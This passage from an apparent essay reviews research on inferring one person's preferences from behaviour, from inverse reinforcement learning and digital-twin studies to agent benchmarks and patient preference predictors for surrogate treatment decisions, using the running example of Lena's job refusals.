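Most methods assume that people usually pick the better option and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which applying this assumption to people who were irrational in some other way harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. An observer who thinks she saw both will conclude that she values them about equally. Similarly, if Lena refused the two jobs after thinking only about the next three months, her assistant could conclude that she cares little about her career.

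Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with the standard models of people, a tiny mistake about how much someone discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can produce a large error in the goals inferred from her behaviour. A better model may therefore not help if it is still slightly wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find cases in which a nearly correct model of a person leads to badly wrong conclusions about their goals, but to construct these cases they had to make the person behave oddly at exactly the moments the observer happened to see. They rule this out by assuming, roughly, that once a person has come to favour an option, they don't turn against it as it becomes more rewarding. The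 average error in the inferred goals is then at most proportional to the error in the model. Small errors in the model also did little harm in their simulations, or when real people played a spacecraft-landing game.

The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask how badly things could go if someone acted on the inferred goals, while Hong and colleagues measure the average error in the goals themselves and accept that an unfamiliar environment could magnify it. They also assume that only one set of goals fits best once the observer has the right model of the person. Their result is encouraging for choices like seat bookings, where an assistant sees many similar examples. It is much less encouraging in Lena's case, because a model that mistakes procrastination for love of a city has more than a small error.

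Even an observer who knows what someone is trying to achieve can have trouble predicting what they will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI agents. In its example, a medical AI's record fits two sets of beliefs about how a disease works. If patients start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would choose one treatment under the first set of beliefs and another under the second. An observer can generally rule out more possibilities when the new circumstances were already common in the record, but Lena's record contains no job offer from a time when her father was well. The paper's proof concerns agents that always do what is best by their own beliefs, so people are probably harder to predict.

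People also learn, so the way they choose can change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human error assume it stays fixed. Lena may have regretted her second refusal and decided to answer differently next time.

### How people manage to read one another

People work out what others want every day, so these results can seem to prove too much. Someone who sees a neighbour run for a bus and miss it does not conclude that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements, and attribute this to shared normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong's example is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, which seems too obvious to count as an assumption.

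A language model may have learned many of these assumptions from text in which people explain their choices and complain about their own weaknesses. Such text is much richer evidence than a list of actions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't show that a language model must fail. A good model would immediately rule out all four pairs in the first table.

Choosing among the three explanations of Lena's refusals is harder, because people's shared assumptions don't settle that either. Those assumptions work best in familiar situations, where people have seen many similar cases and learned how they ended. Most of us know why at most a few acquaintances turned down jobs in other cities, usually because they told us.

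The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to attribute behaviour to a person's character and Indians tended to attribute the same behaviour to the circumstances. Americans would therefore be more likely to explain Lena's behaviour by her attachment to her city, and Indians by her father's illness. An assistant's conclusion might depend on whose explanations were most common in its training text.

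Language models can also answer such questions without saying that they have made an assumption. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models rankings of single items and asked some questions that the rankings could not answer. For example, if someone likes the beach best, then the museum, the zoo and the park, we still don't know whether she would rather have the beach and the park or the museum and the zoo. On comparisons like this, all four models almost always chose the set containing the top item, even when that set held one item and the other held 20. They seldom said that this rule was an assumption.

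The same habit could mislead Lena's assistant. If it knew that she cared most about her father, followed by her career, her income and her friends, it might conclude that she should stay near him however good the job was for the other three. Her ranking doesn't imply that, especially now that he is well.

Hosseini and colleagues tried several remedies. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped with some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer for some questions that the rankings did answer. When the models could write code, they built their assumption into the program and still got every unanswerable comparison of sets wrong. Telling them not to assume anything didn't reliably work. Stronger models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5 and the others tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model from OpenAI), and may do better. But the study used explicit rankings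 in a tidy format, and Lena's emails would leave far more gaps to fill.

### What would tell the three explanations apart

More evidence of the same kind would add little. Even if Lena had refused ten offers while her father was ill, all three explanations would still fit.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that for some biases no number of choices is enough to tell a biased person from an unbiased one. For example, suppose a woman notices only half of the good meals she eats. If one restaurant is good 80% of the time and another 60%, they seem to her to be good 40% and 30% of the time. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose restaurants really are that poor. In simulations, software given up to 800 choices did no better than chance at telling such pairs of people apart.

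Intervening can help with other biases. A person with confirmation bias overlooks disappointments from an option she already thinks well of. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person soon gives it up, while the biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, it took 16 to 27 rounds to tell the two apart reliably. This would not work on the woman in the restaurants. Biechy and colleagues also say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes, and Lena's assistant certainly shouldn't arrange rejections to test her reaction.

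It could instead look for circumstances in which the three explanations would lead her to behave differently:

| Evidence | She loves her city | She keeps putting it off | She stayed for her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offer from before he fell ill | She refused | She hesitated until it lapsed | She considered it seriously |
| Recruiters' messages since he recovered | She declines | She sounds keen, then stops replying | She arranges to talk |
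| The same job, starting in a year | She refuses | She accepts, then asks for a delay | She accepts |

Older emails might provide the first kind of evidence, if Lena lets the assistant read them. The last row is similar to Cao and colleagues' proof, because a later start delays the upheaval but doesn't change the job. The assistant could ask Lena whether she would take the job if it began next year. If she says yes to next year and no to next month, she may be putting off the upheaval, or she may have a lease that runs until the autumn.

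Asking Lena why she refused the earlier offers would quickly confirm or rule out her father's illness as the reason. It would be less help in telling the other two explanations apart, since people who put things off can persuade themselves that they never wanted to go. If she says she has wanted to leave for years but always finds a reason to wait, the assistant still can't infer from her behaviour whether to act on the wish or the habit, and would have to ask whether she wants help accepting.

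## How accurately current systems predict one person's choices

On the first of the four views, a sufficiently accurate prediction of what Lena will do would be enough, even if the assistant didn't know why she would do it. With the earlier figures, the assistant would have to be more than 99.3% sure before sending a refusal without asking her. The main studies of how well language models predict individuals report accuracy of 70% to 75%, and most of that accuracy comes from knowing how people in general behave.

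### What an accuracy figure can hide

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who are each offered a job in another city, 80 refuse and 20 accept. The table shows how well three invented systems might predict their choices.

| System | Correct about the 80 who refuse | Correct about the 20 who accept | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that everyone refuses | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
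| Knows a little about each person | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Knows more about each person | 75 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 |

The first system uses no information about any of these people, and scores 80% because most people refuse. If it gave everyone a 0.8 probability of refusing, it would also be perfectly calibrated. The assistant's estimate for Lena is 0.8 too, and we can't tell from that number alone whether her records contributed anything to it.

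Raw accuracy is the share of predictions that match what people did. When people answer on a scale, researchers often give partial credit, scoring each prediction as 1 − (error ÷ length of the scale). Predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Partial credit makes high scores easy to get. If answers were spread evenly along a scale, always predicting the midpoint would score 0.75 on average.

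People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often repeat the questions after a couple of weeks and divide the system's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a system matches 72% of someone's answers and the person matches 80% of them on the retest, the system's relative accuracy is 90%. A system given no information about the person might still reach 75% on this measure. A system can also be more accurate than the person is consistent. Someone who orders tea on a random 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest will match their own earlier order 68% of the time, but a system that always predicts tea will be right 80% of the time.

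Correlation across people measures whether a system can tell them apart. It is 1 if the predictions track the differences between people perfectly, and researchers count it as 0 if the system predicts the same thing for everyone. The second system in the table is no more accurate than the first, but it identifies half of the people who accept. But correlation misses errors that are the same for everyone, so a system that rates everyone two points too high can still have a perfect correlation.

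The last measure is how much a system improves on a prediction that ignores the individual. The first two systems do no better than predicting that everyone refuses, while the third does ten points better. A company that advertises how well its assistant predicts each user's choices should report this improvement along with the correlation.

### Twins built from interviews and surveys

A digital twin is a language model that predicts one real person's answers from extensive data about them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then filled in surveys and played economic games for money. The model predicted answers that the researchers had withheld from it, and the participants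 answered the same questions again two weeks later.

In the latest version of the paper, the model is Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the test questions come from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. Adding facts such as age, gender and race raised accuracy only slightly, to 60.4%. With the interview and the other survey answers, accuracy rose to 72.8%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

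This gives a relative accuracy of 92%, though papers that cite earlier versions of the study give 85% or 86%. Guessing the most common answer to each question already gives 75%, so a more informative result is that the personal data closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Each twin's answers matched those of the person it simulated 73% of the time and those of a simulation not based on any particular person 64% of the time, so the twins did capture something about individuals.

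Some of this accuracy came just from careful reading, since the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Extra material added little, as accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview. A conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, did as well as Claude at 72.6%, and a small language model trained similarly reached 75.2%. A more powerful general model may therefore not predict much more accurately from the same information.

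The personal data did not help predict what people did with money. In the five games, which included splitting a sum with another person, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins with interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, while using the participants' own retest choices as predictions gave an error of 0.21. The twins' choices were too much like those of people trying to earn as much as possible. The small trained model reduced the error to 0.24 by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

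For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then predicted how each person had responded to 16 classic experiments on judgement and to a set of product offers. Its accuracy was 71.7%, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again. Random guessing would have scored 59.2%, or 72% of that consistency.

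One experiment involved a serious but imaginary decision about a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins, so the twins must have been wrong about at least 41% of the participants. Predicting that everyone would accept the vaccine would have been wrong about 45% of the participants.

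### New questions for the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the twins with a model given no information about the person, which Toubia and colleagues had not done. They invited Toubia's participants to join 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers compared people's answers with those of their twins, which now ran on GPT-4.1.

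| Source of the prediction | Park and colleagues, survey questions | Toubia and colleagues, classic experiments | Peng and colleagues, 19 new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | – |
| Model with no personal data | – | – | 73.4% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | – | 74.6% |
| Model with all the personal data | 72.8% | 71.7% | 74.8% |
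| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 81.7% | – |

The columns use different questions and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In the last column, 500 answers about each person improved accuracy by 1.4 points over a generic model, but did not reliably improve it over a model using demographics.

The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model had only demographics. A correlation of 0.20 means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people, since that share is the square of the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose one person rates their lack of control at 2 out of 7, and another with similar demographics rates theirs at 4. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both, which is one point off for each. Their twins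 might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

The twins' answers were also closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they simulated, and they varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for participants with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. An assistant with the same fault would be least reliable for users whose lives differ most from its default assumptions.

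These results look much worse than Park and colleagues'. Part of the difference may come from the model, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found little improvement. The overlap between the background data and the questions probably matters more. An interview about someone's life covers many of the same topics as a survey of attitudes and circumstances, whereas a personality test contains little about whether someone would accept a hiring algorithm. By the same reasoning, past flight bookings should predict Lena's next seat better than three years of spending records predict her next job.

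Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested whether digital twins could replace some of the people in an experiment (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, September 2026). They used 12 of the Twin-2K-500 tasks, in which different participants had seen different versions of a question. A model can learn that one version gets higher answers without any information about the people who gave them, so they subtracted the average for each version from both the people's answers and the twins', and correlated what was left. The median correlation across the 12 tasks was 0.028.

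In one task, describing the options as losses instead of gains changed people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94. The twins matched the average effect fairly well, but the correlation between each person's choices and their twin's was only 0.003, so the twins were almost no help in predicting which individuals would choose differently from the rest.

The share of human participants that twins can replace is at most roughly the square of the correlation. Replacing 10% of a sample would require a correlation of about 0.32, and the highest in any task was 0.26. When Wang and colleagues simulated studies of the original size that had fallen 10% short of their target, adding twins never made up the shortfall. They also tested predictions of how Americans think the other political party sees them, which should be easier because knowing a person's own party should help.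 The newest OpenAI model they tried, GPT-5.4, had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.22.

The predictions for the 12 tasks came from GPT-4.1 mini, an old model that was small for its time. People's answers to a single odd question also vary from day to day, so no method could reach a correlation near 1. Even so, a system that reproduces average behaviour this well can seem to predict individuals much better than it does.

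An assistant usually has to learn about people from things they wrote for other purposes, not from their answers to questionnaires. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words each on average, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. They then repeated the test without the posts.

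The posts did not consistently make the models more accurate. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. For Google's Gemma, the error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without. GPT-4's error also varied widely between people, from about 0.2 for the quarter of users who were most open to 1.1 for the quarter who were least open. Giving the models more text did not reliably reduce the error. All four models are several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of the same posts.

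### Agents that have to act

Predicting a person's answer is easier than using the prediction to complete a task. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark with 56 simulated users who have more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Agents have to infer these preferences from conversations and from records of browsing, orders and reviews, which also contain irrelevant and misleading entries. Each user makes 10 to 20 requests for deliveries, visits to restaurants and shops, or travel, and some preferences change along the way.

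The table shows results for some of the models when they could read a user's whole history. Each model attempted every task four times.

| Model | Average score | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 66% | 34% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 0.47 | 68% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.47 | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 66% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.42 | 66% | 20% |
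| OpenAI o3 | 0.40 | 65% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 61% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.28 | 50% | 11% |

None of the other models, which included versions of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, scored above 0.47. On about a third of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, even though the user and the evidence were the same. Its score fell to 0.45 when it had to rely on its own notes about the user instead of the full history, as an assistant with years of records might have to.

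Scores fell much further when an agent had to detect that necessary information was missing. For example, a user's preference might depend on who is coming to dinner, so the agent has to find that out before it books. The Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary tasks and 27.4 on these tasks. The DeepSeek models fell from 44.1 to 27.8.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of each user's true preferences. Scores rose, but the Claude models still reached only 51.2 and the DeepSeek models 52.7. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in applying preferences to a particular task, such as deciding which mattered most. The researchers examined the failures of two DeepSeek models and found that agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. Such an agent predicts that the user will want what most people want, as the first system in the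 table of job offers does.

The *VitaBench 2.0* leaderboard of May 2026 includes no models newer than these. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to one invented person, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details that the agent needs. If Jordan wants a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, past bookings show which restaurant that is, but only Jordan can say what time and for how many people.

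The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It was correct about 76% of the details it could have inferred from Jordan's history. At that rate, an agent would get two independent details right only 58% of the time. Claude Opus 5 asked for just 44% of the details that only Jordan knew, and the other models asked for fewer, including Gemini 3.7 Flash at 11%. Telling agents to clarify the task first made them ask more and succeed more often, but more of their questions were unnecessary.

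This benchmark was easier than real life in one respect. Where Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, Ning and colleagues changed the history to make the preference clear. They needed a correct answer to score against, but the change removed cases like Lena's. The benchmark also has only one user, so it can't measure how much accuracy varies between people. Stronger models have come out since October and may do better.

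### Why success with small choices may not carry over

Agents do best when a person has made the same choice many times. *MyPCBench* (2026) includes 11 tasks in which an agent must find a habit in a long record, such as how much the user usually tips. Claude Opus got nine right and GPT-5.5 got five. Tipping habits can be inferred from records because people tip often and in similar circumstances, and the amount appears on the receipt.

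The number of past cases strongly affects how precisely a person's rate of choosing something can be estimated. If Lena had chosen an aisle seat on 190 of 200 flights, a 95% confidence interval for her underlying rate would run from about 91% to 98%. She has turned down both of the similar jobs she was offered, and the same method gives an interval from 16% to 100%, which excludes only very low rates. To reach an estimate like 0.8, an assistant has to rely on other evidence about her or on what other people did. The more it relies on other people, the closer it comes to predicting that everyone refuses.

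Large decisions also tend to be years apart, so more can change between them. Participants in the twin studies answered the same questions again after about two weeks, and their consistency over that time is a poor guide to whether someone would make the same choice about a job two years later. Jordan's habits also change, but the agent can detect a switch from window seats to aisle seats from several recent flights. Lena has made no recent job decision that could reveal a change in her preferences.

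The other difficulty is feedback. If an assistant books the wrong seat, Lena can complain or change it, and the assistant can learn from that. If it turns down a job for her, it never learns what she would have said if asked. Even if she refuses the job herself, nobody will find out how she would have liked it. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure also never checks the predictions it is most confident about. It could ask about a random sample of these as well.

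Poor accuracy on major choices would barely lower an overall accuracy figure, because minor choices vastly outnumber them. Suppose an assistant predicts 1,000 of Lena's choices in a year, ten of them major. If it gets 98% of the minor ones right but only half of the major ones, its overall accuracy is still 97.5%.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing a simulated user's affairs over several weeks, suggests that performance varies with the kind of task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of the seven models, at 32.5. It scored 51.1 on shopping, while rental was among the hardest areas for all the models. The tasks also require planning and persistence, so the low scores don't show that the agents misjudged what users wanted.

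Large decisions may sometimes be easier to predict than small ones, because people usually think about them for longer and may discuss them with friends in messages that their assistant can read. Someone who has written for months about wanting to leave a job is probably more predictable than someone choosing lunch. An assistant can't count on this, though, because people vary in how much they write down, and those who are torn may write arguments for both sides.

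### A study that would measure the difference

To find out how well accuracy on small choices carries over to large ones, researchers would need predictions of both for the same people. They could recruit people who expect to make a major decision within a year, such as applicants for jobs in other cities, and get permission for an assistant to read their records. Before each person answered an offer, the assistant would record a probability for each possible answer. It would also predict some of the person's routine choices in the same month. To avoid influencing any of these choices, it would have to withhold its predictions from the participants and make no suggestions about what to choose.

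The researchers would then compare the assistant's predictions with those from always guessing the most common choice and from a model given only demographic data. They could also ask a close friend of each person to predict the choice. An ordinary retest is impossible because nobody can receive the same job offer twice under the same conditions, but the person's own forecast a month before the decision could serve as a rough substitute. The researchers should report results separately for people whose circumstances had changed since their last similar decision and for those whose had not, because an average over both groups could hide failures in cases like Lena's.

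Suppose that 80% of people refuse, so a baseline that predicts refusal for everyone is right 80% of the time, and that the assistant is right about 85% of the time. If the assistant is right about 10% of people whom the baseline gets wrong, and wrong about 5% whom the baseline gets right, the study would need about 470 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That result would show that the assistant can pick up some differences between individuals, but not that it could decide for them without asking. To test the 99.3% standard, the researchers would need hundreds of cases in which the assistant reported that level of confidence, and most of the 470 people would probably not be such cases.

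Existing surveys could provide a cheaper start. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) examines twins built from socio-economic data, such as employment, family and time use. Where a survey follows the same people for years, researchers could give a model only the earlier years and have it predict who later moved or changed jobs. But such surveys usually record the moves people made, not the offers they turned down, so Lena's two refusals would look the same as two years without a job offer.

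## When the person cannot be asked: predicting a patient's treatment choice

Lena's assistant can ask her when it is unsure whether she wants a job, but doctors often can't ask a patient which treatment they want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key treatment decision arises. Someone else then has to choose, and researchers have argued for almost twenty years about whether software should help by predicting what the patient would have wanted. The case for acting on a prediction is strongest in this situation, because the patient can no longer be asked.

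### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Suppose Lena's father had lost consciousness during his illness, and his doctors asked her whether to try to restart his heart if it stopped. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which means that Lena, as his surrogate, should try to decide as he would have, setting aside what she would want in his place and what she would want for him. The standard is most useful when no option is clearly better medically, for instance when a treatment might prolong his life but leave him unable to speak.

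Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of standards for surrogate decisions. If the patient said in advance what he wanted, ideally in a written advance directive, the surrogate follows that. If he didn't, she infers his wishes from his values, earlier choices and remarks. If she knows nothing about these, she chooses whatever would benefit him most, judged by what a reasonable person would want in his situation. Preference predictors are meant mainly for the second case, where the patient left clues but no instructions. This case is common because only about one in three American adults has completed any kind of advance directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision.

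The most often cited evidence on how well surrogates predict treatment choices is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. In the studies it covered, people who could still decide for themselves said which treatment they would want in imaginary medical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Their 68% accuracy is an overall rate, so some surrogates must do better, though *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the review for the claim that even close relatives rarely exceed 68%.

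*I Wish I Knew*, a Swiss study of older couples, counted an answer as an error only if it got the general direction of the partner's preference wrong. Even so, 41.8% of people were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die, and 30.4% were wrong about how much their partner minded dying alone.

### Predicting from people like the patient

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a detailed plan for a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which wishes. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter his characteristics and get a probability for each option. For Lena's father, the estimate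 might be that 70% of similar men would want resuscitation.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways of using such a figure. It could be one more thing for Lena and the doctors to discuss. It could be a weak default, which the doctors follow unless she objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless they have a compelling reason to think that doing so would conflict with her father's values, so Lena would have to show that he was one of the 30%.

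### Predicting from the patient's own records

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more personal design, which they proposed in 2024. Their Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on one patient's data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, so that its output comes to resemble them. The texts might be emails, blog posts, medical records, and answers the patient gave while well to questions about hypothetical treatments. Developers could give more weight to important sources by training on them more often. Doctors would then describe the situation and ask the model what the patient would want.

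The P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would say something different. Earp and colleagues, like Enoch, use the example of a patient who is terrified of needles. They would not want the model to rule out an intravenous drug for that reason. This aim makes accuracy harder to measure, because the usual tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, including those made out of fear.

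Earp and colleagues intend the P4 as additional evidence for relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision. They have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype.

### Finding what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that software should find what the patient said instead of generating what they might say. In the paper's example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious with brain damage. Life support might save her, but she would be paralysed for life, and she left no directive. A doctor asks a Patient Preference Retriever whether she would want to be kept alive.

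The retriever has already split Alice's messages and documents into short passages and stored each with its date and source. It has converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A language model rewrites the doctor's question as two opposite statements, one in favour of life support and one against. The retriever then finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals.

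The results might include a July 2021 email in which Alice tells her sister that being hooked up to machines isn't living. Evidence for the opposite choice might include a message she sent her partner during an illness in November 2020, saying that she doesn't want to leave her children. Her family can see when she wrote each one, to whom, and in what mood.

Retrieval still involves interpreting Alice's words, because the system selects which passages to show and which side to put them on. Marchegiani's sample output lists her registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, although many donors would want doctors to try everything first. It lists "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an introduction to a new colleague, as evidence for life support, but that depends on what her faith teaches. Vector search can also place a sentence close to its negation, so some passages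 might end up on the wrong side. A relative who reads the original passages can catch such mistakes, but can't tell if the search missed a passage.

Showing the originals also reduces Alice's privacy. A search for her views on life support could reveal an affair to her husband, or a friend's secrets to her family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

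### Drafts that the patient approves

A person who is still well can check a prediction before anyone needs it. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose that people formally consent to a predictor while they have capacity, and confirm that the living will it helps to produce matches their values. Earp and colleagues welcome a similar suggestion by Ballantyne and Style, in which the P4 fills in a directive for the person to edit or approve.

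Funer and Hempeler describe an existing algorithm for resuscitation decisions that could be used this way. The person sees what share of people with similar characteristics would choose resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%, and can then agree or disagree.

Approval makes the document more than a prediction. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence, because by signing it a person decides something and authorises others to carry it out. A prediction can only be evidence, however accurate it is. The fourth view makes the same distinction between a forecast that Lena will refuse a job and her refusing it.

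A patient's signature on a draft living will means less if the patient hardly reads it. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and a tired patient might approve a well-written draft just as readily. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools could nudge people towards certain choices or invent medical facts. Patients could record their own answers before seeing the predictions, which would also show how often the two differ.

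### What the tests have measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor of this kind, built by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others. The predictor used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

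The simplest baseline is to predict "yes" for everyone. In a related sample from the same Swiss survey, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that 65.2% of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, the best model was about five percentage points more accurate than this baseline and made only about a sixth fewer errors. A hospital that relied on the baseline would override every patient who would have refused. The model's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those patients it would have identified.

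The prototype uses conventional machine learning, not a language model trained on someone's emails. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, which the researchers generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted choices it had not seen with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Giving it more than about ten sample answers helped little. Synthetic patients may be more consistent than real ones.

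Other work suggests that a language model may not be the best tool for this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that a few of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney were not enough for a language model to reproduce that person's moral judgements. Simple models fitted to the choices did better.

The highest agreement rates come from the smallest samples. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an agent to speak for them about their future care, and agreed with it on more than 80% of decisions about resuscitation. The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which cites this study, reports 86.7% agreement for an early prototype, which is what 13 agreements out of 15 would give. If each person counted once, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Getting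 people to agree with an agent they have just trained is also easier than predicting answers they have already given. Sim and colleagues conclude that designers need to moderate users' expectations and decide who oversees such an agent and when it should stop.

Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, and they cite Park and colleagues' digital twins as a sign that it may be possible. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the 68% for surrogates is how often their predictions matched patients' choices. The twins' answers matched people's own about 69% of the time in the earlier version of the study that Earp and colleagues cite, almost the same rate as for surrogates. The twins may still predict better than surrogates, but these figures don't show that they do.

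Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by October 2025, 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the predictors' design more than the ethical objections. Predictors imitate advance directives by producing a few general preferences, such as whether a patient wants resuscitation. But doctors treating a severe brain injury face a series of urgent decisions as the prognosis changes, and a general preference may not settle any of them.

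### How stable treatment wishes are

A predictor learns from what people wanted when they produced the data, but substituted judgement concerns what they wanted when they last had capacity. These two times can be years apart.

Information alone can change a wish about resuscitation. The Swiss participants answered a short question about whether they would want it, and estimated the chance that a 70-year-old resuscitated outside hospital would survive to discharge. Only 9.3% picked the correct range from four options, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* also found that people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want resuscitation. Other studies have found that patients' wishes change when doctors explain the likely outcomes and discuss the patient's own prognosis.

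A perfect predictor of the Swiss answers would therefore reproduce many wishes that are based on a mistake. Lena's father might have said yes to resuscitation because he thought it usually works, as it does on television. A surrogate who knew he believed this could consider what he would have said after talking to a doctor. The prototype learned from the answers people gave, so it could not make that adjustment.

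Beliefs can also change more gradually. In another version of Alice's case, she belonged for most of her life to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a close friend she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the old view because it appears most often. Giving recent messages more weight wouldn't help, since she was still expressing the old view to her family. The retriever would at least show both views, with dates.

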